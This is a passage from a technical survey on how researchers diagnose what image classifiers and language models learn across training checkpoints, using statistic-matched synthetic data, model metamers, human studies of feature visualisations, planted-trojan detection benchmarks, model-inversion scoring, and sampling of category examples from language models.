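The last step is to make a testable prediction. If birds begin to replace empty lakes in the "waterbird" samples between two checkpoints, the classifier's accuracy on photographs of waterbirds against land backgrounds should rise over the same interval in most of the runs.

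## Testing checkpoints on synthetic categories with known statistics

When samples from two checkpoints differ, the sampler may have caused the difference. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the examples from the training data instead of drawing them from the network, so that no sampler has to search the network's input space. The experimenter measures some simple statistics of the real pictures in each category, generates artificial pictures that share those statistics but are otherwise random, and counts how many of them each checkpoint classifies correctly.

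The simplest statistics are the mean values of each pixel, which are called first-order. For ships, the means might form a blurry blue picture. Second-order statistics are covariances, which measure how strongly two pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Details such as sharp edges depend on higher-order statistics, which involve products of three or more pixel values. Means and covariances determine a normal distribution, so pictures drawn from one have the chosen first- and second-order statistics and no other structure.

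### An example with equal means

Suppose every picture has five pixels, each averaging zero in both categories. The first two pixels are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is +0.8 in category A and −0.8 in category B. The other three pixels are each +1 or −1 at random, except that their product is always +1 in category A and −1 in category B. Any two of these three are uncorrelated, so the rule about their product does not affect the means or covariances.

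The categories here have the same mean. Quirke and Belrose (2025) proved in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that in this case no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant output, for the usual convex losses. A linear network trained on these pictures would therefore learn to output 50% for every input. A straight boundary to one side of the centre would classify 62% of the pictures correctly, but minimising the loss does not produce that boundary.

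A network that uses covariances can multiply the first two pixels and answer "A" if the result is positive, which is right 79.5% of the time. A network that multiplies the last three pixels is always right. The table shows how checkpoints at these three stages would score on the real pictures and on two artificial sets.

| What the checkpoint uses | Real pictures | Artificial, same means only | Artificial, same means and covariances |
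|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Covariance of the first two pixels | 79.5% | 50% | 79.5% |
| Product of the last three pixels | 100% | 50% | 50% |

During training, the network's score on artificial pictures that match each category's covariances rises and then falls, even though the network keeps improving on real pictures. The rise shows that the network can now use covariances to classify pictures better than chance. The later fall shows that it has come to depend on something the artificial pictures lack, but the test doesn't identify what that is. Growing confidence alone cannot cause either change, because it doesn't change the predicted labels.

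### Training on simplified photographs

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples.) They trained a separate network on each of three artificial versions of the training set, two of their own and one made by other researchers, and tested all the networks on real photographs. For each version, the table shows how long ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, stayed as accurate as an identical network trained on the real set.

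| Training pictures | Statistics they share with real photographs | Steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution per category | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| One GAN per category | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Samples from a diffusion model | A closer match at higher orders | About 2,000 |

For about 50 steps, training on real photographs gave ResNet18 no advantage over training on coloured noise with the same means and covariances. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also held for a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so small random initial weights cannot fully explain it.

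Refinetti et al. (2023) proposed that networks trained with SGD generally use low-order statistics before higher-order ones, a tendency they called the distributional simplicity bias. They worked out why for a single artificial neuron. Its weights first lined up with the difference between the two category means, then adjusted for the covariances, and then for fourth-order statistics. The statistics that set the direction of its boundary changed during training, but the boundary was always a straight line, so the neuron was not learning a more complicated function.

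The GAN and diffusion pictures do not isolate particular orders of statistical structure. No distribution can have third-order structure and none above it, so Refinetti and colleagues had to use pictures that were more realistic in many ways at once. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) controls higher-order structure more finely by setting it directly with coefficients, but it does so for synthetic data instead of photographs.

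Another weakness of the design is that two networks trained on different pictures can be equally accurate without giving the same answers or using the same features. The result was also less clear on CIFAR-100, where deeper networks trained on normal distributions fell behind very early in training. Refinetti and colleagues did not have the computing power to train a GAN for each of the 100 categories, and left the question open.

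### Testing on simplified photographs

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the procedure by training networks on real pictures and testing each checkpoint on artificial ones, which is closer to what a diagnosis requires. They trained two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, in five sizes each for 65,536 steps. They also trained a third architecture with SGD to check that the optimiser did not matter. The training sets were CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, items of clothing, house numbers, and CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 larger photographs.

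First-order pictures were made by drawing each pixel independently from the values it takes in the category. Second-order pictures were drawn from normal distributions, or from a variant that kept every pixel within its valid range. Third-order pictures were also made.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on first-order pictures than on second-order pictures. Accuracy on both then declined, often to below the 10% expected from guessing. Network size made little difference.

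The decline was small for handwritten digits and clothing, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic pictures of them. A late checkpoint can therefore do well on second-order digits without relying on second-order statistics alone. On first-order pictures of house numbers, no network ever did better than chance. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the varied colours, fonts and backgrounds make the means uninformative, as in the example with equal means.

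Some early checkpoints were more accurate on first-order pictures than on real photographs. This can happen even if the pictures are no better as examples of the category, because removing the correlations between pixels makes the difference in means easier to detect. Suppose a network averages 100 pixels, each 0.2 standard deviations brighter in one category than in the other. If the pixels vary independently, their random variation largely cancels and the network is right 84% of the time. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph might, it is right only 56% of the time. Accuracy on first-order pictures can therefore exaggerate how well a network could classify photographs using the means alone.

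The late decline also has two possible explanations. The network may have come to depend on higher-order statistics, or it may respond erratically to noise unlike anything in its training set.

### Giving one category the statistics of another

Belrose and colleagues also edited real photographs, which partly avoids this problem. They changed pictures from one category to have the means and covariances of another, moving the pixel values as little as possible. For a single pixel with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in the original category, and μ₂ and σ₂ in the target category, the edit is

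new value = μ₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(old value − μ₁)

Suppose a pixel averages 0.4 in dogs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.6 in ships with a standard deviation of 0.1. Matching a dog image to the ship statistics changes a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.6 + (0.1/0.2)(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.65. For a whole picture, a matrix replaces the ratio of standard deviations, σ₂/σ₁, so that the covariances between pixels match too.

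After 1,024 steps, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of these edited pictures to the target category. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that still recognised the original objects would assign almost none of them to the target. A milder edit gave each pixel the target category's range of values, including its average, but left the relations between pixels largely intact. In a photograph of a Pekinese dog, with goldfish as the target, this edit made the fur reddish and the grass slightly darker, but the dog was still obvious. On CIFAR-10, networks tended to assign such pictures to the target category between about step 16 and step 4,096, most often around step 512.

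This is stronger evidence than accuracy on noise, because the edited pictures still contain much of the original object. At these checkpoints, the means and covariances often outweighed the object, but even at the peak, ConvNeXt did not assign most of the pictures to the target category.

### Word frequencies in place of pixel statistics

Belrose and colleagues extended the test to language models by writing text as numbers. If the only tokens are "apple" and "pear", "apple" is written as 1, 0 and "pear" as 0, 1, so "apple apple pear" becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Across many texts, the mean of the first number is the fraction that begin with "apple", and the mean of the product of the first and fourth numbers is the fraction that begin with "apple pear". Frequencies of single tokens are therefore first-order statistics, and frequencies of pairs are second-order. A sequence of n tokens is called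 an n-gram.

"Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity" tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on text generated from the n-gram frequencies in its training data. One kind of text matched only the frequencies of single tokens. The other matched the frequencies of token pairs, with each token depending only on the one before it. Pythia's loss on both kinds reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the single-token text, then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again.

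Late checkpoints apparently picked up the frequencies from the artificial text as they processed it, so the second fall does not mean that the models had gone back to relying on pairs. In the largest model, late checkpoints predicted tokens better towards the end of a sequence than near its start, while early checkpoints predicted equally well at every position. A good score late in training can therefore reflect an ability to adapt to the test rather than a rule learned from the training data.

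Belrose and colleagues left out pairs of tokens separated by a gap, because storing them all would have taken too much memory. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) included combinations of non-adjacent tokens. The researchers trained models that can represent dependencies among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, and used them to generate simplified copies of short children's stories. They then tested a separate transformer, trained on the real stories, on these copies. It improved little on the 3-token copies after 10,000 training steps and on the 9-token copies after 30,000, but was still improving on the 33-token copies at 100,000.

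This again requires a sampler, but it runs on the model that makes the copies instead of the one under test. Rende and colleagues started from real stories and ran MCMC for 20 passes, so the copies may have kept some structure from the originals. They found similar losses with 70 passes but acknowledged that some correlations could remain.

### Replications and exceptions

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV language models. The models' word probabilities correlated most strongly with the frequencies of single words early in training, then of pairs, then of progressively longer sequences, up to five words. As the correlation with longer sequences strengthened, the correlation with shorter ones weakened. The test used natural sentences,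 where a word that is likely after the previous four is often likely for other reasons too. It therefore shows less about what the models relied on than a test with artificial text would.

The order also appears in networks that generate images. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a diffusion model on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the model removed noise equally well from real photographs and from synthetic pictures that matched only their means and covariances. After that, it did better on the real photographs. They found the same order on CelebA.

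They also proved, for a simplified model, that the number of examples needed to learn covariances grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number needed to learn fourth-order structure grows at least with the cube of the dimensions. Doubling the dimensions would then require twice as many examples for covariances and at least eight times as many for fourth-order structure. But if the two kinds of structure have related hidden causes, the number needed for fourth-order structure also grows only in proportion to the dimensions, so the delay between learning the two depends on the data.

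Quirke and Belrose tested whether networks need the low-order statistics by removing them from the training pictures. Giving all categories the same means slowed learning in every network design they tried. Giving them the same covariances as well had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt and Swin learned more slowly at first, but after about 16 epochs their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited pictures.

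The edit caused this by transforming each category differently, which left traces that identified the category, and the networks learned to use them. A network trained only on real pictures cannot have learned such traces, so they are a greater danger when training on artificial pictures than when testing on them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers rarely make controlled changes to training data at realistic scales because of the cost.

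The choice of optimiser may change the order in which a network learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. In simplified networks, gradient descent learned features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learned them all together. When they trained networks on handwritten digits with one bright pixel whose position revealed the label, the network trained with Muon began relying on that pixel earlier than the one trained with SGD. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) found that the noise from small training batches can restore the one-at-a-time order. Both papers measured the strength of features, not the order of statistics, so they give a reason to repeat the test with Muon but are not evidence against the earlier results.

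It is also unclear whether low-order statistics are easy to learn because of their order. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that low-order statistics happen to describe these well. One could test this with artificial data in which a third-order pattern is common and a second-order one is rare.

### Features nobody built in

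These tests can only detect whether a network relies on the statistics that the experimenter chose to keep. An artificial "waterbird" with the right means and covariances might be a blue-grey blur with no bird and no recognisable lake. If an early checkpoint classifies it correctly, the arrangement of colours is enough at that stage. If a later checkpoint gets it wrong, the network may have come to rely on beaks or on ripples in the water. To find out which, the experimenter would have to think of ripples and make pictures that contain them without a bird.

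Measuring more statistics soon becomes impractical. For CIFARNet's 64-by-64-pixel pictures, the third-order statistics alone would take nearly eight terabytes to store in full, so Belrose and colleagues matched them one slice at a time. The computation needed to edit the covariances grows with the sixth power of a picture's width, so 224-by-224-pixel pictures would need about 1,800 times as much as CIFARNet's.

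Category samples could help experimenters choose which artificial pictures to build. If accuracy on the artificial waterbirds drops from one checkpoint to the next, an experimenter could draw samples from the network at both and look for features that appear only in the later samples, such as ripples. The next set of artificial pictures could then include ripples without birds.

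## Checks against human observers and planted answers

If a sampled "waterbird" shows ripples, an experimenter may conclude that the network uses ripples. Researchers have tested whether people can draw such conclusions correctly. Some asked people to name generated images or to predict a network's behaviour from them, while others hid a rule in a network and asked people to find it. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024 and used image classifiers. A 2025 re-evaluation showed how much the results can depend on who judges the images.

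### Model metamers

Vision scientists call two different mixtures of light metamers if they look like the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded a network's activity at one layer for a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity there. Every later layer works from the matched one, so the network's later activity and output are also nearly the same for both images.

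A metamer made at the last layer is a strict kind of category sample, because it reproduces the network's outputs for a particular photograph, while an ordinary search only pushes the output towards a category. The distance definition and tilting use nothing from the network except its outputs, so they give the metamer and the photograph nearly the same probability unless the prior favours one of them.

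In each experiment, about 20 people sorted images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs. People recognised fewer of those from later layers, and at the last layers their accuracy was close to chance, although the network still classified the images correctly. Many of these last-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. All ten standard image classifiers showed this decline, as did two spoken-word recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

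The network's activity for a metamer usually matched its activity for the original with a correlation close to 1, and small differences in the match did not predict which metamers people could recognise. A poor search therefore does not explain why people failed to recognise some of them. Changing how a network was trained or built sometimes made its metamers easier to recognise.

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
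|---|---|
| Much larger training sets | Recognition still fell at later layers |
| Training without category labels | Some gains at middle layers, still near guessing at the last |
| Training on photographs with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training with random changes to the pictures | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late metamers stayed harder to recognise than photographs |
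| Smoothing before the network shrinks its internal images | Large improvement at middle layers, little at the last |

The benefit of adversarial training is consistent with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that such classifiers produce more realistic pictures. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted small changes and how recognisable its metamers were. Recognisable samples are therefore not a reliable sign of a robust network.

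Feather and colleagues used no image prior, because a prior can hide the difference between what a network responds to and what people see. When they did add a preference for smooth images to the search on an ordinary AlexNet, people recognised more of its metamers, even though the network had not changed. Adversarial training produced a larger gain.

Each metamer is good evidence that the later layers ignore whatever distinguishes it from the photograph. However, the search does not sample all possible metamers evenly, so its results do not show what fraction of them look like noise.

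### Predicting a unit's response

An image can also be useful if it helps people predict what a network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on units in the middle layers of an image classifier. Each unit responds to some pattern wherever it appears in a picture. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that did not, and had to say which was which. For reference, they had either synthetic images made for that unit by activation maximisation or the photographs that activated it most.

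The synthetic images gave participants information about the units, but photographs gave them more. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no reference images. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants.

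*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that synthetic images gave people no clear advantage in finding what causes a unit to respond. Supporters had argued that these images isolate the cause, whereas features such as a dog's eyes and face appear together in photographs. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic reference images and between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, which included ordinary photographs and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time.

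The largest of these experiments, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. For every network, photographs helped observers more than synthetic images did. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but still less helpful than photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time.

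They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having participants judge photographs at about the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the most extreme ones in the dataset. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. An image that shows what activates a unit most may therefore be a poor guide to how the unit responds to pictures that activate it only somewhat less.

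These experiments are an imperfect test of category samples because they examined units inside the network rather than its categories. They also used activation maximisation, so they do not show whether a representative set of samples would have helped more. The questions were about photographs, which favours photographs as reference images and leaves out the unusual inputs that only samples can reveal.

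### Images that bypass normal processing

Researchers can even build a network whose synthetic images have nothing to do with how it processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a few units to a standard classifier to detect whether the input was a photograph or an image from a search. The output for "feather" worked as before on photographs but followed a unit for donuts during a search, so a search for a feather produced a donut. Changing the whole output layer in this way reduced the classifier's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical synthetic images, with no loss of accuracy.

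Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly these arrangements, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified network. They generated an image for each category and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of that category. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category would score 1 and photographs of different categories would score 0. The generated images scored about 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network, which means they were no more similar to photographs of their own category than photographs of other categories were. Their scores rose only in the last third.

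Anyone can run this check on category samples at every checkpoint. A low score is a reason to be cautious about using a sample to explain how the network handles photographs, but it does not mean the sample misrepresents the network. Similarly, a late-layer metamer can differ greatly from its photograph in the early layers and still correctly show what the later layers cannot distinguish.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what activation maximisation can guarantee. Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and which inputs produce them, and uses this to predict the function's values for other inputs. Without strong further assumptions, there is always another function with the same extremes for which those predictions are no better than guessing the midpoint.

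The two normal categories used earlier illustrate the problem. On the range from −10 to 10, sigmoid(2x) and sigmoid(2(x − 5)) both have their highest value at 10 and their lowest at −10, and the two functions differ very little at either end. But the boundary between the categories is at 0 under the first function and at 5 under the second, so an input of 2.5 has a 99.3% probability of belonging to category 1 under the first and 0.7% under the second.

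The proof covers a function's extremes, not samples from its whole distribution. With a flat prior, accurate samples of category 1 would spread from about 0 to 10 under the first function and from about 5 to 10 under the second, so they would distinguish the two functions. This is a good reason to prefer sampling to activation maximisation, provided the sampler can reach all the regions the network assigns to the category.

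### Finding planted triggers

A stricter test is to plant a rule in a network and see whether people can find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans, which are rules deliberately trained into a network so that a trigger produces an unrelated category. For example, their ResNet-50 learned to classify many pictures containing a fork as a cicada. They planted 12 trojans of three types:

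- **Patches**, such as a small smiley face pasted onto the picture.
- **Natural features**, such as a fork or a sandwich that was already in the photograph.
- **Styles**, such as redrawing the whole picture with the texture of jelly beans.

Nine methods generated or selected ten images for each trojan. A separate group of 100 people looked at each method's images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the highest score, but its lead was not statistically significant.

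No method succeeded on the four style trojans. If people were only guessing on those, an overall score of 49% would mean about 67% on the other eight trojans. The styles worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, while the natural features worked on only 31% to 43%, so weak learning does not explain why the styles were hard to find. A cue missing from a network's samples may therefore still strongly affect its classifications.

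The benchmark also shows that a search's results depend heavily on how it builds its images. Two of the nine methods used the same classifier and searched for images that activated its output for the target category. The one that drew images with a small pattern-producing network was among the best, while the one that built them from waves of different frequencies was among the worst.

Searching on the category's output worked better than searching on internal units strongly connected to it, which is encouraging for category samples. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that already contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

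*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that RFLA-Gen2, one of the new methods entered in the competition, beat the earlier record of 49%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists RFLA-Gen2 first, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. The entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

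| Method | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE, from the 2023 benchmark | Natural images that resemble synthetic triggers | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Images with a very weak prior | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Images refined by a diffusion model, with captions | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A ranked list of words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Images from an adjusted image generator | 4 of 4 |

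Again, the strength of a trigger did not predict how easy it was to find. Four of the five entrants found the chair, which worked on only 17.6% of pictures, while three found the potted plant, which worked on 40%.

Some of the wrong answers may have identified real associations that the network had learned. The potted plant made the network answer "punching bag", but the SNAFUE entrant guessed boxing gloves. A network could easily learn to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs, but the competition gave credit only for the planted rule.

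The two methods that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs, for example, looked for words whose meaning affected the trojaned network more than it affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The organisers had planted the trojans by training a finished classifier further, so this comparison resembles one between an earlier and a later checkpoint. The methods' success suggests that comparing checkpoints can help people pick out newly learned rules. But TextCAVs generates no images, so its success does not show that category samples are the best way to compare checkpoints.

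The competition also showed a weakness of ordinary category samples. The Prototype Generation team found that maximising a category's score tended to hide the trojans behind stronger natural features. For example, maximising the "bullfrog" score is more likely to produce frogs than smiley faces, even if the network labels both "bullfrog". RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD dealt with this by penalising images that resembled the target category. An experimenter looking for unexpected cues could similarly generate inputs that the network labels "bullfrog" but that do not look like frogs.

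Prototype Generation is also a response to the problem Geirhos and colleagues raised. Its designers used a weak prior so that its images would activate the network more naturally. The method found three of the four secret triggers but was last on the organisers' list for the main task. The competition scored only whether people could identify the triggers, so its results do not show whether more natural activity makes images more informative.

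Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be easier to find than real faults, because networks tend to learn them strongly. Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier, since people only have to recognise the right answer. Every test used a fully trained network. To test the 2017 proposal, an experimenter could save checkpoints while planting a trojan, measure when the trigger starts to work, and see whether people first notice it in samples from the same checkpoint.

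### Reconstructing known categories

A face classifier has one category for each person, so experimenters know what a correct sample should look like. Privacy researchers study whether the faces in the training data can be reconstructed from such a classifier. They usually give the reconstructed images to a second classifier, trained on the same people, and count how often it identifies the intended person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that this procedure greatly overstates success.

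They rescored the results of 27 earlier set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model that can compare pictures. Gemini judged whether each reconstruction matched real images of the intended category. Among the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, the second classifier accepted the share shown in the last column of the table.

| Classifier and task | Accepted by second classifier | Accepted by Gemini | Rejected by Gemini but accepted by second classifier |
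|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, faces | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| VGG16, faces | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | 82.0% | 74.6% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-18, small photographs of objects | 66.0% | 45.0% | 57.7% |

In the first row, the second classifier accepted 94.6% of the reconstructions that Gemini matched to the right person and 90.1% of those that Gemini did not. Acceptance therefore provides almost no evidence of a match, raising its probability only from 28.4% to 29.4%. In the second row, the classifier accepted non-matching faces slightly more often than matching ones.

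In one test, the second classifier accepted 89% of the non-matching reconstructions but only 0.9% of real photographs of other people. Testing the second classifiers only on real photographs would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Gemini also misjudges some reconstructions. Ho and colleagues had four people assess each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people considered a match and 23% of those they did not. If those error rates applied to the first row of the table, people would accept about 8% of the reconstructions, not 28%. In a separate comparison with human judgements, the false-positive rate was 43.7% for the second classifier and 15.1% for Gemini, but Ho and colleagues do not say which reconstructions these figures cover.

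Much of the likeness depended on having a suitable image model. With the same ResNet-18 classifier and reconstruction method, Gemini accepted 34.5% of the faces when the image model was trained on photographs and 1.6% when it was trained on faces in works of art. The usual score, the second classifier's acceptance rate, fell much less, from 95.9% to 72.5%, so it did not reflect most of this dependence.

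A reconstruction that looks like somebody else can still be accurate for diagnosis, although it is a failure for privacy purposes. It shows that the classifier can assign an image to a person without the features people would use to recognise them. Discarding all such images would remove evidence about what the network classifies as that person.

*Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) scores reconstructions by their visual similarity to training images. This can detect copying, but a typical new picture of a cow could score badly because it shows a different cow. The paper also uses extra objectives that encourage reconstructions to resemble the training data, so part of the similarity may come from those objectives.

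### Why a second classifier is a poor judge

Ho and colleagues attribute the false acceptances to patterns that mislead many networks trained on similar data for the same task. This is plausible, but the two classifiers may instead have learned the same real cue, such as the shape of someone's eyebrows. Both could then accept a face that has the right eyebrows but doesn't look like the person. The comparison with real photographs cannot distinguish these explanations, because other people's faces would usually lack both the misleading patterns and the real cue.

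Even a perfect second classifier would evaluate samples poorly, because p(y|x) does not measure how typical an input is of its category. In the earlier example of two normal categories, any correct classifier assigns an input of 9 to category 1 with near certainty, even though that input is about 80 trillion (e^32) times less probable within the category than one at its centre.

Imperfect classifiers can also share mistakes. If two networks learn from the same Waterbirds pictures, both may label an empty lake "waterbird". Their agreement would confirm that the training data encourage this rule, but not that the label is correct.

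Other networks can sometimes be useful judges. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all their other image networks and averaged the results. The layers whose metamers these networks recognised most often were usually the ones whose metamers people recognised most often too. But the average covered almost 30 networks with varied designs and training, and a correlation across layers does not show that the networks judge any single image correctly. The metamers also came from a search without an image model, so many looked like static. A varied group of networks may help filter out static, but people still need to judge harder cases, such as a realistic face of the wrong person.

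Comparisons between networks can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues examined two versions of ResNet-101 designed to resist reconstruction. The second classifier accepted 34.2% of the faces from the first version and 43.5% from the other, while Gemini reversed the order, accepting 25.1% and 19.5%. In a checkpoint study, relying on a judge like this could lead researchers to conclude that samples had become more like their category when they had become less like it.

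The judge's error rate also depends on how the sampled network was trained. The second classifier accepted 82.7% of the faces that Gemini rejected for an ordinary ResNet-101, but only 14.9% for a version trained with altered labels. A correction worked out at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong at the next, so people should label some samples from every checkpoint.

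## Category samples from language models

A language model can produce an example of a category without an outside sampler or image model. Given the prompt "Name a bird", it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws a token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. This gives an exact sample from p(text | prompt), the model's distribution over replies, without a search that could get stuck in one region. But the distribution reflects both what the model has learned about birds and how it tends to answer questions, such as by giving the most familiar example.

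### Eighty robins in a hundred replies

Suppose a model asked to name a bird replies "robin" 80% of the time and divides the other 20% evenly among 49 species. It correctly classifies all fifty species as birds, and rejects bats and butterflies, when asked about each animal separately. On average, 100 replies would include only about 17 of the fifty species. A less frequent species, such as the penguin, would be missing from 66% of sets of 100 replies. An experimenter would need about 730 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it.

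Other ways of sampling the same model give very different results.

| Sampling method | Share of robins | Species expected in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| "Name a bird" | 80% | 17 |
| "Name a bird" at temperature 2 | 22% | 40 |
| "Name a bird other than a robin" | 0% | 43 |
| Draw animals evenly from a list and keep those the model classifies as birds | 2% | 43 |

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. The third row assumes that the instruction removes robins and changes nothing else. The last row uses Bayes' rule with a flat prior over inputs.

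*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) cites experiments in which typicality strongly predicted which members of a category people produced. A language model that names robins more often than other birds may have learned which birds people find typical, so the pattern is not necessarily a mistake. Its replies are poor evidence that it knows few other birds.

### Turning choices into samples

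People also name some birds far more readily than others, and psychologists have a way to sample a person's category without asking for examples. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, showed each participant two objects, the current state x of a Markov chain and a proposed change x*, and asked which one came from a category c. The chosen object became the current state for the next trial. If the proposals are symmetric and people choose x* with probability

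p(x*|c) / (p(x*|c) + p(x|c))

then their choices act as the acceptance step of an MCMC sampler. An object three times as probable as its rival should win 75% of the time. As with MALA, this rule makes moves in the two directions balance, so the chain visits objects in proportion to p(x|c).

The method depends on people choosing between objects at random, in proportion to p(x|c). If they favour the better object more strongly than this, the chain samples p(x|c)^γ for some γ above 1, which has peaks in the same places but less spread. For a normal distribution, γ = 4 halves the standard deviation. If someone always picked the better object, the chain would search for a peak, much like activation maximisation.

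Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories they had taught participants, who learned to tell farmed fish, whose heights followed a normal distribution, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly. The chains recovered the average height of the farmed fish well but tended to overestimate how much those heights varied. The analysis covered 40 of the 50 recruits. Leaving out eight whose chains never crossed probably made the method look more reliable than it was.

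Randomly changing a photograph's pixels rarely alters it in a meaningful way. Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, therefore ran the chains over the codes of an image generator. In their first experiment, 50 participants made over 3,200 choices between generated faces for the categories male, female, happy and sad. Each participant continued the chains where the previous one had stopped, so the samples describe the group rather than any one participant. Another 30 people preferred the average faces from these chains to those from an older method that compares unrelated random images, even when the older method had twice as many trials.

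In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues collected 41,600 samples from 650 participants for ten categories, including birds, using a generator trained on ImageNet. They then used the samples to classify real photographs into five categories at a time. Accuracy was between 35% and 42%, compared with 26% and 30% for the older method and 20% for guessing. The samples therefore captured a little about the real categories. The chains may have been too short, or the generator may not have been able to produce the images people had in mind.

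### Language models as participants

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used GPT-4 in place of human participants. They sampled the colours it associated with six things, including chocolate, lemons and grass, with each colour written as three numbers. They compared the results with colours chosen by people, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

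| Method | GPT-4's task at each step | Average distance from human colours |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Give a colour for the object | 0.96 |
| Yes or no | Decide whether a random colour matches | 0.96 |
| Choice | Pick the better of two colours | 0.91 |
| Gibbs sampling | Fill in one missing number | 0.95 |

The choice method came closest to the human distribution for four of the six objects, while the direct request came closest for strawberries. But all the distances are near the maximum. This may be partly due to sorting 500 samples per chain into 1,800 bins, since even two sets from the same broad distribution could overlap poorly. The comparison also cannot show which method represents GPT-4 best, because if GPT-4 had learned an odd colour for chocolate, an accurate sampler should return that colour and score badly.

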